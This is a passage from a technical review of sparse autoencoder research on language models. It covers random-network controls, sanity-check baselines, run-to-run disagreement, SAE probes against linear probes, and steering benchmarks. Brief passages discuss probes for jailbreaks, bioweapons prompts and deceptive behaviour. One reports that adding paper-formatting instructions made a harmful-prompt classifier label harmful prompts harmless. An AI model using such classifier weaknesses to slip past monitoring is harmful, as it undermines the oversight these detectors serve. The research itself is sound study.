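A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. For Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had latents that scored high on both entropy and interpretability, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. One would expect this combination from a latent for a concept. Entropy alone is a crude measure of abstraction, since a latent that responds to a meaningless jumble of tokens also has a high entropy.

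### How much comes from the text

One reply to this experiment is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and that a random network passes it on. Heap and colleagues made a version of this argument themselves. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, plus some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ says how strongly each one is present, with most entries at or near zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

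$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. An SAE could find them even though nobody trained $W$.

Real networks also contain steps that are not plain multiplication. When the team passed artificial data through a small random network with such steps, the output was easier to represent sparsely than the input, even when the input was noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore add some of the structure as well as preserve it, and the team left open which effect matters more in a transformer.

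Either way, the experiment does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks it more likely shows that automated interpretability is still poor, and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computation a model has learned, but later changed the title to focus on the metrics. The abstract of *Automated Interpretability Metrics* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) says that scores are similar "in many settings" and that a high average score is no guarantee by itself. The entropy results support this narrower claim better than the original one.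 They also leave a gap in the early case for SAEs, because comparisons within one trained model cannot show how much of a latent's readability comes from training.

### Averages that hide the busiest latents

The usual average also gives rare latents too much weight, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in the March 2025 update announcing their team's change of priorities. Researchers normally sample latents at random and average their scores, so a latent active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on every second token. An SAE with thousands of rare, trivial latents can therefore score well even if nobody can interpret the few latents that are active most of the time.

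Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 9,990 are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an interpretability score of 0.9. The other ten are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The mean score is 0.8996, so the ten bad latents barely lower it. But on a typical token, about ten good latents and five bad ones are active, so someone trying to learn what the model was representing there would be unable to interpret a third of the active latents.

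Smith and colleagues explored weighting each latent by how often it is active. If latent $i$ has a score of $s_i$ and is active on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, the weighted score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The sum in the denominator is simply L0. In the example it is 14.99, and the weighted score is 0.77.

EleutherAI scored more than 7,000 latents from SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that the low-scoring latents were the ones active most often. Its researchers could not tell whether these latents had no simple meaning or the method used to describe them was too weak.

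The weighted result depends on the text used to measure the frequencies, and a latent for something rare but important, such as a threat of violence, will hardly affect it. Weighting also does not replace a random control, because a latent for a single common word is both frequent and easy to describe.

### Partly random SAEs

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They built three handicapped versions:

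- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so chance largely decides which text activates each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

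If the standard metrics measure how well an SAE has learned the model's concepts, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. The main comparisons used SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed while leaving others alone.

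Those figures take the best baseline separately for each metric, and no single baseline achieved them all. The results for the BatchTopK design show the difference:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

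Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two SAE designs at three places in two models, with three training runs of each. The fully trained SAE was significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs each, the other comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs were equal. "Match" is therefore too strong a word, although the gaps are smaller than most users of the metrics would have expected.

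The soft-frozen decoder came closest, but it is also the least random of the three. The team calculated that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the region any latent can reach. However, a latent does not have to match the concept exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. Under a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a concept, the RAVEL score fell modestly, to 0.68, and the probing score to 0.64.

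The encoder of a soft-frozen SAE is also free to learn. Because the encoder decides when a latent is active, and a description only has to predict that, the frozen encoder is the fairest control for readability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5 and trained latents averaged 0.90. Its probing score of 0.64 is about what SAEBench reported for single entries of the raw activation at the same layer. Some random latents are therefore readable, but training the encoder makes far more latents readable.

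Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known concepts, using 3,200 artificial directions in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The ranking was similar on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, with Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on that data, but they used different training settings and also scored latents on when they were active.

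Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the metrics and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each metric.

### Same data, different latents

Even if training adds something real, separate SAE runs might not find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. If a model has one true set of concepts and SAEs uncover it, the runs should produce the same latents.

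Latents have no natural order, so the two researchers first had to pair them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE a different partner in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.90 to B1 and 0.80 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.10 to B2. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for an average of 0.50. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825.

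Paulo and Belrose matched the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same proportion of shared latents.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. An earlier EleutherAI post had reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, so the exact figure is uncertain. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many more SAEs they trained.

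Agreement across runs depended heavily on the SAE's design. ReLU and Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes an extreme case, in which SAEs trained with little computing power seemed to have finished learning, judging by their reconstruction error, but their directions agreed across runs hardly better than random ones. Still, the fall in agreement with size counts against the hope that bigger SAEs will converge on a complete list of features.

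Researchers can't use Gemma Scope to test whether an SAE's latents depend on its random seed. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones were interpretable too. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an interpretability score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other run responded to odd characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. This mismatch doesn't necessarily make the first latent a mistake, since the second run may have divided up the same legal text in a different but also usable way.

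Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up a model's activations. Smith and colleagues argue that an imperfect approximation could be good enough to debug a model or detect deception. That is reasonable for a latent that someone has found and tested on a task, but it does not justify the more ambitious plan to list everything a model represents and confirm that something dangerous is absent. Even if an SAE from one training run has no latent for deception, an SAE from another run on the same data might have one.

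## Do sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than linear probes?

If latents match concepts, a classifier that uses a few well-chosen latents (an SAE probe) should need less data than a linear probe and work better on unfamiliar text. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights, one for each entry of the activation. With 20 labelled examples, countless settings of those weights fit perfectly, and many rely on coincidences in those examples. An SAE probe with 16 latents has only 16 weights, each for a latent that should already match a concept.

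The argument for SAE probes applies only when labelled data is scarce or differs from the text the probe will be used on. Otherwise, SAE probes are at a disadvantage, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation and a linear probe can use all of it. The largest test with scarce or mismatched data found no consistent advantage for SAE probes.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

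In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones, then tested them on other synthetic prompts and one set labelled "human". They used SAEs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data.

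A classifier must combine the activations of a prompt's tokens or choose among them. The simplest method is to use only the last token, which the model reads after all the others. Another is max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across the prompt. With max-pooling, SAE probes did as well as probes trained on raw activations for the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. For the human set, the raw-activation probes did slightly better in the Claude experiment.

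The largest gain came on prompts the team had translated into other languages or converted to encodings such as base64. On these, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the probe on raw activations. The result comes from a single dataset, and the team gave no margin of error.

The SAE probe was also easier to inspect. One latent that was active on instructions for formatting academic papers counted heavily towards "harmless", because such instructions came mostly with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. When the team added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the probe on raw activations classified nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Phrases that the team had found by looking at individual activation entries, such as thanks for the model's help, were much less effective.

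### A test on 113 datasets

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues released a much broader test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope. The team collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows logically from another.

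For each text, the team recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token at layer 20, where the baselines did best on average. They passed this activation through a Gemma Scope SAE and ranked the latents by how differently they behaved on the two classes:

$$d_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\right|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ is the average value of latent $i$ on the positive training examples and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ is its average on the negative ones. If a latent averages 3.1 on texts that mention a living room and 0.1 on texts that don't, its $d_i$ is 3.0. The team kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them, with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

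They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The number of latents in the SAE hardly affected the results, but probes did better with a higher L0 and when more latents were kept in the probe. They therefore used the highest L0 available at each size. They made that choice after looking at test scores, which if anything helped the SAEs slightly.

Five baselines worked on the raw activation:

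- logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe;
- logistic regression after principal component analysis had reduced the number of dimensions;
- *k*-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which adds up the output of many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

### The quiver of arrows

With several SAEs, two numbers of latents and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. A researcher who picks the winner after seeing the test scores will count that luck as a real advantage. Someone building a detector has to choose before knowing the test result, so Kantamneni and colleagues designed a comparison that imitates this choice. They called it the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow:

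1. Train the five baselines and score them on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.
2. Pick the baseline with the best validation score and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and pick the best validation score again.
4. Record the test AUROC of this second choice and subtract the first.

If $m$ is the method chosen from the baselines and $m'$ the one chosen when SAE probes are also available, the benefit of having SAE probes is

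$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m') - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m)$$

Suppose that three methods have these scores:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Without the SAE probe, the researcher picks the linear probe and gets 0.89. When the SAE probe is added, the researcher picks it instead and gets 0.88, so $\Delta$ is −0.01. If the validation data had still favoured a baseline, $\Delta$ would have been zero.

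In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck and then score worse on the test data. But the procedure doesn't explain the result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression when the two were compared directly.

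### Four harder conditions

The team had expected SAE probes to lose in standard conditions, so the real test of the hypothesis was in four harder ones:

| Condition | What the team changed | How it compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Imbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
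| Shifted data | Test examples of a different kind, on eight tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The quiver test requires validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when labels are flipped or the data are shifted, so the team compared two fixed methods in those cases instead.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size, class balance or level of label noise, even though the selection procedure chose them on as many as 40 datasets in some settings. They had plenty of chances to help on the smallest training sets, where the argument for them is strongest, because several methods often had perfect validation scores there and the team broke those ties in favour of the SAE probe.

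The team repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs, in standard conditions and with scarce data, imbalanced classes and noisy labels. SAE probes did well on a few tasks but again brought no overall gain.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training data. One of the eight tasks was to recognise "living room" in French translations after training on English sentences. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test and 0.64 on the French one. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English and inactive on the French. It had detected an English phrase, although its automated description mentioned living rooms and parlours in general.

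The team also tested whether irrelevant latents had caused the probe to fail. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Using only the top latent raised the AUROC on the French sentences by 0.024, which is small compared with the drop from 0.99. The ranking was also not very reliable. The latent that did best on the French sentences, with an AUROC of 0.65, had a description about laboratory equipment, and o1 had ranked it last.

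These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's gain on translated prompts. The two teams used different models and SAEs, and Anthropic's classifier could use many latents from the whole prompt. In an earlier post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels blamed the failure on the Gemma SAEs' mostly English training data. If they are right, the problem is specific to these SAEs, but a user would still have to find out which latents work only in English.

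### How the positive results disappeared

That earlier post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" (2024), came out of a two-week research sprint and covered more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, they won on more than 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

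They later added a note to the post saying their results were now "substantially more negative". A second post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how an SAE result would look promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Some early wins for SAEs came from comparing the best test scores. When they had to choose a method using validation scores, they could not reliably tell where the SAE probe would be better.

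#### Pooling over the whole prompt

A second apparent gain came from using every token, as Anthropic had done. On a random sample of datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when limited to the last token and 19.6% of the time with max-pooling across all tokens. But the baselines still used only the last token, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of using the rest of the text.

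Max-pooling doesn't suit raw activations, because a high value in one entry has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead gave the baseline an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to use:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ are two learned vectors of the same length. The product $x_t \cdot v$ measures the evidence for the concept on that token, as an ordinary linear probe does. The product $x_t \cdot q$ sets how much the token counts, and the fraction turns these products for all tokens into positive weights that add up to 1.

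Suppose a text has three tokens, with $x_t \cdot q$ equal to 0, 3 and 0, and evidence values of 0.1, 2.0 and −0.3. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the score is about 1.8. A probe on the last token alone would score −0.3 and miss the concept.

Once the baselines could use this method, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but had not tested it. The exact rates deserve some caution because Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages. The percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, which would make the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% a difference of five datasets.

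#### The grammar dataset

The most striking early result came from CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. When its activation conflicted with a label, the label often looked wrong. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

To check, the team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By that measure, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. They then trained a linear probe and a 128-latent SAE probe on the original labels and tested both, along with the single latent, against the majority verdict. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent did best, followed by the SAE probe, with the linear probe well behind. Kantamneni and Engels had explained that the single latent was too simple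 to learn the errors in the labels.

This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. The three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so if the latent was better on the mislabelled ones, it must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. Anyone who didn't already know which labels were wrong would have gained nothing from choosing the latent. The majority verdict was also unreliable. For example, the majority rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct English.

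Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the linear probe could expose bad labels. They listed the sentences labeled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most were clearly ungrammatical, including the one about tobacco.

The same thing happened with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it activated mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts ended with a full stop more often, and the human texts ended with a space more often, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style. The team later ran its linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

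The authors still thought SAEs had two practical advantages here, though they measured neither. Descriptions of the latents were already available online, so finding the problem took much less work. They also expected the linear-probe method to miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important signal in a dataset.

### Was it a fair test?

A commenter on the second post argued that using layer 20 for every task put the SAEs at a disadvantage. A model might represent a concept clearly at layer 10 and only indirectly at layer 20. A linear probe can make up for this by combining hundreds of weakly related directions, but an SAE probe with 16 latents can't. The commenter proposed running the quiver test with every method at several layers. Someone replied that the fixed layer did favour the baselines in principle, but doubted that it made a big difference. The paper doesn't settle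 the point, since the layer was chosen by how well the baselines did.

The same commenter doubted that even a perfect SAE would outperform linear probes. Some tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another, may not correspond to any single concept in the model. Others may involve so many concepts that 16 or even 128 latents are too few. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly conceded that a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

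Artificial data, where the true concepts are known, supports this. In their appendix, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that linear probes detected the 4,096 most common concepts with an average AUROC of 0.9999, which a perfect SAE could hardly have improved on. However, these probes were trained on well over a million examples, so the result doesn't show whether perfect latents would help someone who has only ten.

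A more basic objection is that people who already have labels for a concept don't need an SAE to find it. SAEs were meant to reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this distinction for a model trained on physics data. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for that task. But without using labels, the SAE separated two properties of the data that principal component analysis merged into one component.

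The probing results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as classifiers, but they provide little evidence about how useful SAEs are for discovery. They also count against the broader hope that latents would correspond to the concepts people care about, because such latents should have made good classifiers.

### Results that favoured SAE probes

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for SAEs on safety tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and toxic text in several languages. They used all the latents rather than selecting some. They summed each latent's values over the whole text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a classifier on the results. On multilingual toxicity, this gave F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with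 0.80–0.85 for a probe on the raw activation.

That probe used only the last token, so the experiment has the same weakness as the early pooling result. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the ones and zeros in their own pooled test, and the SAE probes got worse. However, they used max-pooling and kept only 128 latents, so their test did not exactly repeat the original. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two studies differ in their pooling, latents, classifiers and baselines, so no single choice can explain the disagreement.

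At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes with max-pooling generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation, except on sentiment with little training data, where the last token probably already held most of the useful information. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help, but Tillman and Mossing did not try attention pooling, so their result shows that an SAE is a good way to use the whole text but not that it is the best way.

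Tillman and Mossing got still better results from "prompted probing". They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. This method needed the fewest labelled examples. It matched or improved on the plain linear probe in all four tests on unfamiliar data, while SAE probes did worse than the plain probe in two of them. Prompted probing takes more computation because the language model has to process the text again with the question. They recommended SAE probes when that extra computation is impractical.

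A team at Apollo Research had already used linear probes to detect deceptive behaviour, in some cases with a similar follow-up question. Tillman and Mossing describe the results as strong and often better than those of methods that use only the model's text. Detecting deception was one of the main hopes for SAEs, and any SAE probe for it now has to compete with linear probes, which are simple and work well.

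SAEs did worse in other comparisons. Simpler methods outperformed them on the concept detection test in AxBench, a benchmark mainly for steering. Linear probes also did better than SAEs in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

### Few examples and new combinations

Later studies revisited the two conditions in which SAE probes were expected to help. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied cases where a developer has caught a model misbehaving only a few times but has plenty of examples of normal behaviour. They tested linear, SAE and attention probes, among others, on spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding negative examples is a simple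 way to compensate for scarce positive ones, and it doesn't require an SAE.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. On the kind of question used for training, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single SAE latents about 80%. On other kinds, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe failed, but badly on yes-or-no questions. For several of the new datasets, the team also found good latents that its search on the training data had missed. An SAE may therefore contain a latent that generalises well, but a user cannot reliably identify it without examples of the new kind of question.

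*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why both methods fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a probe can learn a rule that works only for the combinations in its training data.

Suppose that concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). Some training texts contain A and B and have the activation (1, 1). The others contain B and C and have the activation (−0.8, 0.4). The linear probe for A that separates the two groups by the widest margin multiplies the entries of an activation by 1.8 and 0.6 and adds the results. The two groups score 2.4 and −1.2, so the threshold is halfway between, at 0.6. A new text with A and C has the activation (0.2, −0.6) and scores 0, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses A.

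In principle, an SAE could avoid this by identifying which few concepts add up to the activation. But in experiments with known concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs failed on new combinations too, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. The researchers first suspected the encoder, which estimates the active latents in a single step, so they replaced it with sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best combination separately for each activation. This did not close the gap when they kept the SAE's directions, but it worked almost perfectly with the true ones.

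On Pythia-70M, sparse coding with directions learned without an SAE beat probes on the raw activation. It was the only method trained without labels to do so. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. But the method for learning the directions broke down in the synthetic experiments when the number of concepts grew large, so it is not yet a replacement for SAEs in big models.

Improved SAE designs have not changed the result on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* introduced a design that clearly beat earlier ones on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks but was only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

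## Can sparse autoencoders steer a model as well as a prompt or finetuning?

Researchers also hoped to use latents for steering, which succeeds if the concept appears in the model's output. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration didn't compare steering with any other method, and a user could get a similar effect by prompting the model to keep mentioning the bridge. In 2025, the AxBench benchmark compared SAE steering with prompts, finetuning and simpler steering vectors, and SAEs scored far below prompts. Researchers have since raised the SAE scores, mainly by choosing latents more carefully, but a prompt still does better on AxBench's open-ended task.

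### Adding a direction or clamping a value

The simplest way to steer with a latent is to add its direction to the activation on every token:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of latent $f$, $m_f$ is the highest value the latent normally reaches, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, which the researcher chooses. If $m_f$ is 40 and $\alpha$ is 2, steering adds $80 v_f$.

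The team behind the Golden Gate demonstration used clamping instead. They ran the activation through the SAE, fixed the latent's value at $\alpha m_f$, decoded the result, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the other latents cancel out, which leaves

$$x_{\text{clamp}} = x + (\alpha\, m_f - z_f)\, v_f$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's value before the change. On a token where the latent is inactive, $z_f$ is zero and clamping does the same as adding.

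With either method, a low steering factor has no visible effect and a high one makes the text incoherent. A fair test therefore has to measure both how much of the concept appears and how much the steering damages the text.

### How AxBench works

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They sampled 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts range from concrete ones, such as rental services and their equipment, to vague ones, such as statements about the nature and condition of entities. Each concept is the description of a particular latent, so the team used that latent to test the SAE.

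Most of the other methods learn from examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions and worked the concept into each one. For contrast, the Gemma model itself wrote 72 normal responses. The examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

AxBench has two halves. In the detection half, each method scores new texts for the presence of a concept, and AxBench measures the AUROC of those scores. Some negative examples are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banking, such an example might be a text about a river bank.

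In the steering half, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the researcher steers it. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method cannot score well by ignoring the concept or by repeating its name over and over.

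*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later run of the benchmark. With a latent for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this response 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5 overall. With a latent for China turned up, Gemma recommended sights in Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. This response got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so it scored 0 overall.

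Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each concept. They chose the factor that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

### The competing methods

For the prompt baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept in its answers, and the team placed it before the user's request. For finetuning, the team used several methods, including LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices on the 72 positive examples.

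Difference-in-means is the simplest of the steering vectors. It averages the activations on the positive examples and subtracts the average on the negative ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^{+}|}\sum_{x \in H^{+}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^{-}|}\sum_{x \in H^{-}} x$$

Here $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the two sets of activations. The researcher uses the same direction for both halves of the benchmark, measuring how far an activation extends along it for detection and adding it to the activations for steering.

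Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction $w$ for both jobs at once. The detection score on token $i$ is $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot w)$. During training, the method also adds $w$ to every activation in the text, multiplied by the average of the $k$ highest detection scores:

$$x_i' = x_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

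Training adjusts $w$ so that the model, with this addition, assigns high probability to the positive examples. A penalty on the remaining detection scores keeps the direction from responding to everything. The resulting direction has to be useful for both recognising and producing the concept.

### What AxBench found

These are the averages over the four places in the two models:

| Method | Uses labelled examples | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
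|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA finetuning | Yes | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | No | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled data | Yes | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompts beat SAE steering on about 94% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Prompt scores also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to over 1.0 on Gemma-2-9B, while SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. The SAEs for the smaller model were trained on its base version, before instruction tuning, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But the SAEs for the larger model were trained on its instruction-tuned version, and they scored hardly better.

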